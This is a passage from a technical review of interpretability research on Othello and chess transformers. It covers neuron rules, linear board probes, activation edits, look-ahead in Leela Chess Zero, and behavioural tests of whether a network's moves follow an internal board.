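Singh and colleagues' accuracy measure can miss large effects of ablating the neurons. It counts a position as correct if none of the *K* most probable moves is illegal, where *K* is the number of legal moves. Across all 60 squares, ablation reduced this accuracy only from 99.996% to 99.4% in the target positions, but this small drop doesn't show that the neurons are unimportant. In one example, ablation lowered D1's score from 8.56 to 4.05, which cut its probability to roughly 1% of what it had been. The position still counted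 as correct because the highest-scoring illegal square had a score of only 2.19, so D1 remained among the top *K*.

### The neurons without a rule

The trees explain at most 70% of the variance for the remaining 1,135 neurons in layer 5 (55% of the layer). These neurons may not follow rules at all. Singh and colleagues mention that they could instead encode continuous quantities, or take part in computations spread over groups of neurons or attention heads, where no single neuron has a meaning of its own.

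Some of these neurons may also follow rules that are too long for the trees. To recognise a run of one or two discs along a line, a tree needs at most four questions:

- Is C1 EMPTY?
- Is D2 YOURS?
- Is E3 YOURS?
- If so, is F4 MINE? If not, is E3 MINE?

Checking for a run of three discs takes five questions, so a tree of depth four can only approximate the rule. Of the 960 possible patterns, 428 have runs of three or more. Long runs are probably much rarer in play than short ones, so a neuron that detects runs of every length could get a high *R*² from a tree that handles only the short ones. But a neuron that responds mainly to long runs, or that covers several lines using output from earlier layers, would count as unexplained even though it follows a definite rule.

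The 913 neurons with a good score, about half the layer, aren't fully explained either, since an *R*² of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. The decision trees partially describe many neurons, well enough to predict which of them matter for a given line. For the rest, we don't know how much of the unexplained variance comes from rules too long for the trees to capture and how much from neurons that follow no rules.

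### Legal moves before the full board

If the network worked in two strict stages, it would finish computing the board before it started computing which moves are legal. The next table shows how often the board probe of Nanda and colleagues was wrong after each layer, and how often the top-ranked move was illegal when they applied the network's final output step after that layer.

| After layer | Squares the probe gets wrong (%) | Top-ranked move illegal (%) |
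|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 21.5 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The same output step applied to an untrained network gives an illegal move 85.6% of the time. In the trained network, nearly four out of five top-ranked moves are legal after a single layer. The error then falls by a quarter to two fifths per layer up to layer 4, and by more than two thirds per layer from layer 5 on, where the best-described pattern neurons are. So there are two stages, but they overlap. (The last figure is higher than the 0.01% that Li and colleagues reported, on a different set of games.)

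The early guesses could rest on simple cues. In the 2024 project, illegal squares next to an occupied square tended to score higher than other illegal squares. Being next to a disc is necessary but not sufficient for a legal move, and the network represents which squares hold discs by the end of the first attention layer. In a game's first few moves, the network sometimes gets both the board and the legal moves right in the same layer, which Nanda and colleagues attribute to memorisation, since the number of openings is limited.

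From about move 30, the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. Nanda and colleagues consider two explanations for this reversal. The network may contain several circuits, including one that finds legal moves late in the game without the full board. Alternatively, simple circuits in the early layers may produce a rough answer, which later layers correct using the board.

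Part of the reversal probably comes from how the two tasks change over a game. The test takes as many top-ranked moves as there are legal ones, so the network doesn't have to work out how many moves are legal. After 20 moves, 40 squares are empty. If 10 of them are legal, there are about 850 million ways to choose 10 squares from the 40, so knowing which squares are empty doesn't help much. When 6 squares are empty and 5 of them are legal, there are only 6 ways to choose the 5. If all 6 are legal, knowing which squares are empty is enough for a perfect answer. Meanwhile, the board state gets harder to work out, because there are more discs and longer histories of flips. These trends should produce some reversal even in a network with no special circuit for late positions, as long as its early layers contain a few crude cues.

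This can't be the whole explanation, because the reversal persisted when Nanda and colleagues required only the squares that make the current legal moves legal to be correct. A network that goes strictly from board to moves should have those few squares right before it gets the moves right. The network must therefore rely partly on the crude cues to find legal moves.

The heuristics do not replace the board, however, because edits to the represented board still work after move 30. If the network had switched to a separate method for late positions, these edits would have had no effect. About 6% of the errors remained after the late edits (0.112 of 1.988), compared with 4% in the test that covered the whole game, so the late edits may have been slightly less effective.

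Step-by-step refinement fits both findings better than a separate late-game circuit that bypasses the board representation. On this reading, the early layers produce an estimate that is often right because late positions are easy to predict, and the later layers use the board representation to correct it when the two disagree. There are still several circuits, as in the first explanation, but they all contribute to one score for each square. The edits don't show how often the final layers make a difference in unedited late positions. If the cues and the board representation nearly always agree, the board representation may seldom be needed there.

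### How much probability goes to illegal moves

If the network determined legality from a complete and correct list of patterns, it would give illegal moves no probability. Cao and colleagues measured how much probability the synthetic model gives illegal moves in games it generated. They divided these moves into three kinds: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal if it were the opponent's turn.

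The probability of an illegal move stays low throughout the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. The main text of the paper presents this as the probability at that particular move, but the appendix defines the curve as

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₜ),

where *p*ₜ is the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves at turn *t*. This is the chance that at least one illegal move has occurred by then. Spread evenly over the game, 7.1% corresponds to about 0.13% per move. It also means that the rise over the game is not in itself a sign that late moves are riskier, since a running total of this kind tends to grow even if the risk per move is constant.

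The curve ends below 11.5%, the share of sampled games that contained an illegal move, partly because it leaves out some positions. A game drops out of the average once it contains an illegal move, and the researchers skipped positions in which the player to move has to pass. The network may well be most likely to go wrong in those skipped positions, because the move list doesn't record passes.

This is consistent with a top-1 error of 0.01%, which depends only on the highest-ranked square. Suppose there are ten legal moves, and the network gives illegal squares 0.13% in total and splits the rest evenly among the legal moves. Each legal move then gets nearly 10%, far more than any illegal square. Even if one illegal square got 7.1% at a single turn, each legal move would still get about 9.3%. But sampling moves from these probabilities will eventually produce an illegal one. If the 0.01%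 error rate holds in games where the network always plays its top-ranked move, about 0.6% of 59-move games should contain an illegal move, compared with the 11.5% observed with sampling.

The 2024 project suggested that the remaining errors might be rare cases that the learned rules don't handle. Long runs, or squares whose colour has changed many times, could be such cases. Sorting the illegal moves by these features would test that idea fairly directly. It would also test whether the errors arise in the network's representation of the board or in the step from the board to the moves.

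### Detecting an illegal move after the fact

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the activations encode whether a move is legal. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and examined the residual stream after layer 5 at that move. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another probe classified moves as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

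The probe did worst on moves to occupied squares, although occupancy is what the network computes first and most reliably. Training included no illegal moves, so it gave the network no reason to learn a response to them, and the probe has to rely on a move's side effects. These may be small for a move to an occupied square, whereas a disc placed alone in an empty region produces an unusual board.

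Their other detector needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the residual stream moves from one position in the list to the next,

*d*ₜ = ‖**z**ₜ − **z**ₜ₋₁‖,

and compares this with the usual distance at the same point in legal games. Illegal moves tend to produce shorter steps than usual. The final score compares the average of four steps starting at the suspect move with the average of the four steps before it.

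The detector's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen legal move, was 0.68 overall, where chance is 0.5. It was about 0.76 for moves that trap nothing and about 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. At the best threshold, the detector caught 66% of violations and wrongly flagged about 32% of legal moves. Measuring the steps between the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the AUROC to about 0.75.

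The step may be shorter because an illegal move flips nothing, so less of the board changes. If so, the detector picks up the missing flips rather than the broken rule itself. Either way, the result is a correlation. Cao and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether pushing the activations in these directions would make the network play a chosen kind of illegal move.

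## Board tracking and move choice in chess transformers

A chess network mainly has to track where the pieces are, because squares empty and fill throughout the game, while each piece keeps its colour and, unless it is a pawn that promotes, its type. In Othello, a square that holds a disc stays occupied, and the hard part is working out the disc's colour.

A chess square can be empty or hold one of six types of piece in either colour, so a model has to distinguish 13 possible contents instead of the three in Othello. The legality of an Othello move depends only on the lines that run out from its square, but a chess move is illegal if it leaves the player's own king in check, which can depend on pieces far from both ends of the move. Castling and en passant captures (of a pawn that has just advanced two squares) depend on earlier moves as well as on the current position. Most chess networks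 also learn from games that people played to win, so they can lower their loss by predicting which legal move a player is likely to choose.

### What the notation leaves out

Toshniwal and colleagues used a notation that gives a move's starting and destination squares. PGN (Portable Game Notation), the usual format for chess records, normally gives only the piece and its destination. For example, "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3, so the reader has to know which knight can get there.

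Pins make board tracking harder. A piece is pinned if moving it would expose its own king to check. In the opening 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Bb4 4.e3 O-O 5.Ne2, White has knights on c3 and g1 before the fifth move, and both are a knight's move away from e2. The c3 knight can't go there because it is pinned between the black bishop on b4 and the white king on e1. PGN adds a letter or number to tell two knights apart only if both can legally make the move, so "Ne2" here means the knight from g1. To work out that g1 is now empty and c3 is not, a network must account for the bishop, the king and the empty square on d2.

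In the other notation the same move is g1e2, which shows directly that g1 is now empty but leaves out the type of piece. Only a knight can move from g1 to e2, but a king, a queen or a rook could play a move such as e1e2, and a network has to trace the piece back through earlier moves to find out which it is.

### Two networks trained on human games

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers on PGN text from 16 million Lichess games. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both use vectors of 512 numbers. Each token is a single character from a vocabulary of 32, so to play "Nf3" the networks must output "N" before they output "f3".

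Karvonen deliberately chose human games. Nanda and colleagues had successfully edited the board representation in the Othello model trained on synthetic games but got poor results with the one trained on championship games, which raised the question of whether good board representations need artificial data. Karvonen suspected that the championship model had seen too few games, and used about 120 times as many.

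The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and the 8-layer network 99.6%. If errors were independent and the networks made 40 moves per game, about 8% and 15% of their games, respectively, would contain an illegal move. Against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish 16, which plays at roughly 1300 Elo, the 16-layer network scored 64% and the 8-layer network 46%, with draws counting as half a win. Karvonen compared 100 of the games with the training data, and by the tenth turn none matched a training game. A blog post on an earlier version of the work, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), lists castling, promotion, en passant and pins among the rules that such a network learns.

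### Reading the chess board

For each square *i* and layer *l*, Karvonen trained a linear probe

*P*ᵢ,ₗ = softmax(*A*ₗ *W*ᵢ,ₗ),

where *A*ₗ is the residual stream after layer *l* and *W*ᵢ,ₗ is a table of 512 × 13 learned numbers, one column for each possible content. On 10,000 games outside the training data, the best probes got 99.6% of squares right for the 16-layer network and 99.1% for the 8-layer one.

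Probes on untrained networks got about 75% right, so the baseline is high. At least half of the squares on a chess board are always empty, and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time. In their study of sparse autoencoders, Karvonen and colleagues tested how much this matters by excluding empty squares and pieces that had not left their starting squares. The F1 score of a linear probe on a chess network fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, so the probes evidently do more than recognise the starting position. An autoencoder trained on the stream after the first layer scored 0.01 on the same test.

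Readers of Karvonen's first results objected that high accuracy per square can hide many wrong boards, as it can in Othello. At 99.1% accuracy per square, as few as 42% of boards could be perfect. The share is probably higher, because chess errors tend to come in pairs. For example, a network that attributes "Ne2" to the wrong knight gets both c3 and g1 wrong. If every imperfect board had exactly two wrong squares, 71% of boards would be perfect.

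The probes located one's own king somewhat better than the opponent's, with F1 scores of 0.998 and 0.985 in the 8-layer network and 0.997 and 0.983 in the 16-layer one. This fits the training task, since a legal move can't leave one's own king in check, but the difference is small and Karvonen doesn't analyse it.

### Relative labels again

Karvonen and colleagues found that linear probes on chess networks, like those on Othello networks, succeeded with MINE/YOURS labels and failed with white/black labels. The white/black probes presumably failed for the same reason as in Othello, which is that a weighted sum can't multiply a piece's relative owner by whose turn it is to get its color.

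The relative format is slightly less convenient in chess because white's pawns move up the board and black's move down. Knights, bishops, rooks and queens move the same way for both players, so a network can still avoid much duplication by using the same rules for both colours.

Karvonen trained one set of 64 probes per layer at white's moves and another at black's. Within each set, MINE always refers to the same colour, so colour labels would have worked just as well. The difference comes from training the sets separately, so that neither has to account for whose turn it is. Because the two sets have separate weights, their accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the same directions for both players, which would be expected if it applies the same rules to both.

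### Player skill

Information about the players' strength can help a network predict human moves. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict white's Elo rating from turns 25 to 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network, but most players in the data had similar ratings, so even poor predictions could have a low average error. A second probe classified players as below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time for the 16-layer network and 88.6% for the 8-layer one, compared with about 70% for the untrained networks.

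The skill probes were most accurate at the last layer, while the board probes peaked earlier. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board state and a range of candidate moves in parallel with an estimate of the players' skill, which then influences the choice of move in the final layers. This evidence is weak, because skill probes on untrained networks also became more accurate in deeper layers, a result Karvonen calls peculiar.

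Editing the network's activations shows more directly that it uses its estimate of skill. Karvonen took the average activations from 2,000 high-skill games and subtracted the average activations from 2,000 low-skill games. He then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the network played Stockfish. The table gives the win rates in percent, again counting a draw as half a win. Games marked "random start" began with 20 random moves.

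| Network and start | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Random moves resemble very weak play, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random starts as low-skill. The network may therefore play badly after a random start because it predicts how weak players would continue. Adding the skill vector restored much of its playing strength, so weak play in an unusual position doesn't by itself show that the network has stopped representing the board accurately.

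### Deleting a piece

To test whether the network uses its internal board, Karvonen took a piece that the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream, leaving the input move list unchanged. Karvonen then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece. In the 16-layer network, the share of legal moves rose from 40.5% before the edit to 92.0% after it. In the 8-layer network, it rose from 41.0% to 90.4%.

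Davis and colleagues later got a similar result with the same kind of test, but a network could pass it just by not moving the deleted piece. Another of Karvonen's results is stronger evidence, because it shows that the networks sometimes treated the deleted piece's square as empty. After the edit, 14.6% of the 16-layer network's moves were illegal on the real board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the edited one. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only because of the deletion, as when a queen moves to the square where the pawn still stands. For the 8-layer network, the figure is at least 8.6%.

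Single-layer edits worked best in the middle of the 8-layer network. The share of moves that were legal on the edited board is shown below, with layers numbered from 0.

| Edited layer | Legal moves (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 47.6 |
| 3 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 85.5 |
| 5 | 77.2 |
| 6 | 56.8 |
| 7 | 42.5 |

Editing the last layer was hardly better than no edit, and editing the first two was much worse. The best layers to edit were similar to those in Othello, where Brodjian and colleagues could overwrite the board only after layers 3 and 4. Karvonen's best results came from editing several layers, and the remaining failures seem to depend partly on the edit's strength. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each position, about 98% of positions had at least one that led to legal moves. This is an upper limit because it involves choosing the strength after seeing the result.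 The edits also had side effects, such as making the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

These results show that a network trained on human games can represent the board linearly and use that representation, at least in chess and with millions of games.

### Reading check from a plus sign

PGN marks a check with a plus sign, although the position already shows whether a move gives check. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* describes what happens when a move puts white in check but the sign is missing. Almost none of the autoencoder features that predict check well became active, and the network had almost a 40% chance of ignoring the check and predicting an illegal move. Artificially activating the features made a king move much more likely, as if white were in check.

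In the training games, a missing plus sign reliably means there is no check, so the altered move list contradicts itself. Relying on the sign is a sensible way to predict ordinary games. But a network that derived legality only from its internal board would have detected the check without the sign, so the transformer's ability to follow the rules about check depends partly on the notation.

### How a chess network might compute its board

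Mei's workshop poster *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (2025) proposes an algorithm for how a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN computes the board. Mei describes the mechanism as previously unknown. The proposal does not yet have the neuron-by-neuron support that parts of the Othello account have.

The rules of chess suggest where such an algorithm would differ from Othello-GPT's. With start-and-end notation, the latest move that mentions a square usually determines whether it is occupied. The square holds a piece if it was the move's destination and is empty if it was the start. Castling and en passant are exceptions, because they also change squares that the notation doesn't mention. An attention head could usually determine whether a square is occupied by attending to its latest mention. Othello-GPT's heads mostly select moves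 by their distance back in the list, and they could not use this method for colour, because a move that flips a disc doesn't name the disc's square.

PGN records the square a piece moves to but usually not the square it left, so a network given a knight move to e2 has to infer where the knight came from. The answer depends on where the player's other knight is, and occasionally on pins. These chains of inference are usually shorter than the chains of flips in Othello. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* tried to think of systematic calculations to write into Othello-GPT's weights by hand and couldn't come up with much. For chess, looking up the latest mention of each square would at least be a start.

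Comparing networks of different depths also gives some indirect evidence about how they compute the board. Karvonen's 8-layer network represents the board most accurately at layer 6, but the 16-layer network doesn't reach similar accuracy until layer 12. Both may refine the board gradually over the layers they have. If they instead ran a procedure with a fixed number of steps and finished as early as possible, they would reach that accuracy at about the same layer. But training doesn't reward an early finish, so the deeper network could also be running the same fixed procedure in later layers.

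### Exact boards across architectures

In Othello, a transformer's limited depth prevents it from updating a fully computed board move by move. Recurrent networks do not have this limit because they carry a hidden state forward and update it after every move. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) compared a transformer with three recurrent designs (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet) on chess.

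The networks are trained to output the game state directly rather than predict moves. The input is a list of moves in start-and-end notation, with one token per move. After every move, the network predicts 75 labels. Of these, 64 give the contents of the squares, and 11 cover whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant and two move counters. A state counts as exact only if all 75 are right. The training data come from 10 million Lichess games. One test uses human games, and another uses random legal games cut to the same lengths.

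The table gives the percentage of exact states. "Best recurrent" is the highest score among the three recurrent designs in each test.

| Layers | Transformer, human games | Best recurrent, human games | Transformer, random games | Best recurrent, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 52.0 | 12.4 | 26.5 |
| 2 | 74.4 | 99.1 | 39.1 | 88.4 |
| 4 | 99.86 | 99.94 | 92.5 | 98.1 |
| 6 | 99.96 | 99.99 | 97.4 | 99.0 |

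The transformer's weakness at one and two layers fits the depth limit. With six layers it nearly catches up, and on random games it does better than SLiCE, which gets 96.6% of states right. Six layers are evidently enough to compute almost every board in human games, which average about 69 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

The same network makes an error in about one state in 2,500 in human games and one in 38 in random games of the same length. Every move token in the random games also occurs in the training data, so unfamiliar moves can't explain the gap. Memorized sequences don't explain the high score on human games either, since it remained at 99.95% when Walker and Lyons left out every sequence of moves that appears in the training data. The six-layer transformer seems to have learned a method that relies in part on patterns common in human games. Liu and colleagues found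 this kind of failure in shallow transformers on much simpler machines.

In the same study, the two-layer transformer gets 99.45% of labels right in human games, but only 74.4% of its board states have every label right. If errors were independent, that figure would be 66%, so the errors cluster in the same states.

When Walker and Lyons left the random games at their full length, about 328 moves on average, the six-layer transformer got 72.9% of states exactly right but tracked only 4.9% of games correctly from start to finish. It got all 64 squares right in 81.3% of states, and many of its other errors were in the move counters, probably because human games seldom reach such high move numbers. Gated DeltaNet got the whole board right more often than the transformer (87.4% of states) but the exact state less often (61.2%), because it got both counters right only 65.9% of the time.

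Since these networks were trained on the correct board after every move, their scores indicate what each design can learn about chess. Karvonen's networks were not trained this way, and next-move training may produce a less accurate representation of the board even if the architecture could support a better one.

### Looking ahead from a given board

Other chess networks receive the position as input and only have to choose a move. The dispute about heuristics also applies to them, because a strong move could come from calculating what happens next or from recognising familiar patterns. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such calculation in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. They removed the search and studied only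 the network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that still has a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It has a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, and attention moves information between squares.

They wanted positions that are hard to judge without calculation. From 900,000 puzzles with a single winning first move, they kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of Leela could not. In their main example, white moves a knight to g6, black must capture it with a pawn, and white then checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

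The researchers tested this with *activation patching*, in which they run the network on a position but replace one activation with its value from a slightly different position. They chose differences that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Replacing the activations on the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares averaged 0.55. (They exclude the destination of the first move and the square where the two positions differ, both of which should obviously matter.)

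One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. When the researchers set the single attention weight for that connection to zero, the correct move's log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights at once had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces. Of the network's 360 heads, the researchers counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination, to make it harder for the network to compute what the piece would do there. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

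Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's destination *t*₃ from the first move's destination *t*₁:

Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax*ᵧ*(**h***ᵧ*ᵀ *U*ᵀ*V* **h**_(t₁) + *c*),

where **h***ᵧ* is the vector for square *y*, and *U*, *V* and *c* are learned. The formula has the same form as an attention score between two squares. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

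Together these experiments make it likely that, in positions of this kind, Leela represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one. The result may not extend to other positions, because the selected puzzles are unusually difficult, Leela solves all of them, and they over-represent sacrifices. In 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original set, and the results were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

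They also don't have a precise account of the algorithm. A network might associate the pattern of pieces before a typical sacrifice with the square of the final move, without working through the moves in between. The results for the piece-movement heads are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, since the network seems to need information about what the piece can do from its new square. But a detailed enough store of multi-move patterns could still produce similar results.

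*Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) applied the output step after each layer of the same Leela network. Playing ability improved steadily from layer to layer, much as Othello-GPT's predictions do, but the network's preferences among moves did not change steadily. This pattern is compatible with either calculation or accumulated heuristics.

### Sparse pathways in Leela

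Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to trace the whole computation behind a move in BT4, a newer version of Leela. They trained sparse replacements for the attention and MLP layers, which express each layer's output as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. For a given move, they removed features one at a time, kept those that most affected the move's probability, and then measured how these features affected one another. They call the resulting network of features a reasoning pathway.

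In their main example, white can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than a pawn capture on g7 (35.8%) and slightly more than a queen capture on d7 (26.1%). The capture on h7 works because a white bishop on d3 protects the queen and black's rook on f7 doesn't defend the square. The pathway represented both facts. When the researchers blocked three attention features from carrying information from d3 to h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 23.4%. When they copied a feature for the rook's defensive coverage onto h7, as if the rook defended it, the probability fell to 9.3%.

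The network was less confident in the checkmate largely because of a white pawn on g2 that has nothing to do with it. Removing the feature that detects the pawn raised the checkmate's probability to 90.6%, and removing the pawn itself raised it to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower confidence to an overestimate of defensive concerns. A procedure that only checked whether a move gives mate would ignore the pawn, so in this example the network seems instead to add up many partial considerations, some of them misleading. This is only one position, though, and the researchers chose it for a detailed case study.

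Lin and colleagues compared pathways more broadly by taking the 100 most influential features for each of Leela's two preferred moves. On average, the two sets shared 7.05% of their combined features, or about 13 of the 100 in each set. The overlap fell to 1.63%, or about three features, when Leela clearly preferred one move, and rose to 13.7% when both moves started on the same square. Lin and colleagues conclude that Leela evaluates moves in parallel. Some of this separation probably follows from Leela's design, because its output step computes each move's score from the vectors for that move's start and end squares.

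The features are easier to interpret than single neurons. Three chess players rated how consistently each unit responds to one kind of situation on a scale from 1 to 5, and MLP features averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for MLP neurons. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, short rules predict the behaviour of nearly half of the neurons in layer 5 fairly well. Some of Leela's features perfectly match simple descriptions such as "the opponent has a knight here", but descriptions of tactics fit less well. A feature for squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one had a precision of 67% and a recall of 10%, so it matches its label only partly.

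Edits of this kind also need good controls, because an edit can clearly change a network's output without showing that the network uses the concept the researchers had in mind. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) studied a different chess transformer, with 270 million parameters, in which a linear probe could detect pins. Changing the activations along the pin direction changed the network's evaluation of positions. But an equally strong edit along a nearly perpendicular direction, which represented only that a king and a long-range piece stood on the same line, had a larger effect, and the recommended move rarely changed.

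### From a given board to an inferred one

Leela receives the board as input, so the Leela studies provide no evidence about how a network works it out. Jenner and colleagues describe board tracking as orthogonal to their question. The studies also don't show that a network trained on move lists looks ahead. Leela's attention can carry information from h4 to g6 because each square has its own vector. Karvonen's networks have one vector per character of text, and each vector represents all 64 squares in the same 512 numbers, so these networks would need a different mechanism.

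Models that have to work out the board from the moves would also have fewer layers left for calculating ahead. Leela can use all 15 of its layers to choose a move, while Karvonen's 16-layer network doesn't have an accurate board until about layer 12. It could start evaluating moves before then, much as Othello-GPT starts finding legal moves before it has every square right, but a calculation several moves deep would then start from a position that may contain mistakes.

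## Tests of whether behaviour follows the board

A network that picks its moves from an internal board should treat the same moves as legal in a given position, however the game reached it. It should also eventually behave differently in two positions that allow different play. Researchers can test both without looking inside the network by comparing its predictions for different move sequences.

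### Positions that look alike

The lists "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5" lead to the same board with white to move, and white's only legal moves are C4 and E6. A network that follows the board should allow those two moves after both lists. After either move, it should also allow the same continuations for both lists.

It is harder to check that a network tells different positions apart, because different positions can allow the same next moves. Black's openings C5 and D6 produce different boards, but white can reply C4, C6 or E6 to either. The table shows black's legal moves after each reply.

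| White's reply | After opening C5 | After opening D6 |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | B3, C3, D3, E3, F3 | B3, C3, D3, E3, F3 |
| E6 | F3, F4, F5, F6, F7 | F3, F4, F5, F6, F7 |
| C6 | C7, D6, E3, F4 | B6, C5, E3, F4 |

A network that confused the two openings would make no mistake about white's reply, and could make one about black's next move only if white played C6.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its tests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem from formal language theory. Applied to a game, the theorem implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. (Late Othello boards that differ only in discs that can no longer affect any move count as one state.) The *Myhill-Nerode boundary* from one state to another is the set of sequences that are legal from the first and become illegal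 from the second only at their last move. The boundary from the position after C5 to the position after D6 contains "C6, C7" and "C6, D6", along with longer sequences that begin with moves legal from both positions.

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect-4 to show that checking only whether the next move is legal can be a poor test of whether a model tracks the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet with 1,000 rows its next move is legal in more than 99% of states. The same model fails to recover any of the boundaries between states, meaning the shortest sequences of moves that are legal from one state but not from another.

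### Compression and distinction

Comparing a network with the game requires a rule for which moves the network treats as legal. In Vafa and colleagues' definition, the network accepts a continuation if it gives each move a probability above a threshold ε, set at 0.01. The network's boundary between two move lists *s*₁ and *s*₂ is then the set of shortest continuations that it accepts after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂.

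Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the states that the two lists lead to, *B* the true boundary between them, and *B*ᵐ the network's. Then

recall = share of *B* that the network accepts after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂,

precision = share of *B*ᵐ that is legal from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂.

The *distinction* test uses pairs of different boards and reports both numbers. The *compression* test uses two lists of moves that lead to the same board, so the true boundary is empty. The network scores 1 if its own boundary is also empty, and 0 if it accepts any continuation after one list but not after the other.

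Nobody can check every continuation, so Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations per comparison. They ran 1,000 samples of each test on both models from Li and colleagues.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship model | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

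The synthetic model's compression score is impressive because the test is strict. With about 50 moves left in a game, 30 continuations contain about 1,500 moves, and a single disagreement counts as failure. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), which compares chess positions written out by language models with the true ones, gives the general probability that a sequence of *m* moves passes as *p*ᵐ, where *p* is the probability that each move passes. At *p* = 0.999, only 22% of boards would pass. If disagreements are independent, a score of 0.98 implies a disagreement on roughly one move in 75,000.

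By the same arithmetic, the championship model would pass on only about one board in 2,000 even if its predictions after two move orders agreed on 99.5% of moves. Its score of 0.00 therefore shows that the order of moves affects its predictions, but not that it treats the two move sequences as unrelated positions.

The sampling also limits what the synthetic model's scores can show. For the compression test, the researchers used boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached. Random games diverge quickly, so nearly all of these boards must come from the first several moves, before long histories of flips build up. The continuations run to the end of the game, but they are identical lists of moves after two openings that reach the same board. For the distinction test, the researchers randomly drew two different boards reached after the same number of moves. Such boards will often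 allow different next moves, and few pairs are likely to be as similar as the positions after C5 and D6.

### Detours

In the detour test, the network plays its top-ranked move at each turn, but with some probability Vafa and colleagues replace that move with another legal one. The replacement is either random or the legal move the network ranks lowest, which they call an adversarial detour. The table gives the share of games in which the network plays no illegal move.

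| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship model, random detours | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Championship model, adversarial detours | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic model, random detours | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic model, adversarial detours | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

When each move has a 1% chance of being a random detour, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one. The championship model plays an illegal move in 34% of all games at this rate, or about three-quarters of the games that contain a detour.

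Its perfect score without detours is surprising too. On human games outside its training set, its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and at that rate only about 4% of complete games would be legal throughout. The likely reason for the difference is that its own favourite moves keep it in familiar positions. (If every game began from an empty move list, they would in fact all be the same game, since always choosing the top-ranked move leaves nothing to chance.)

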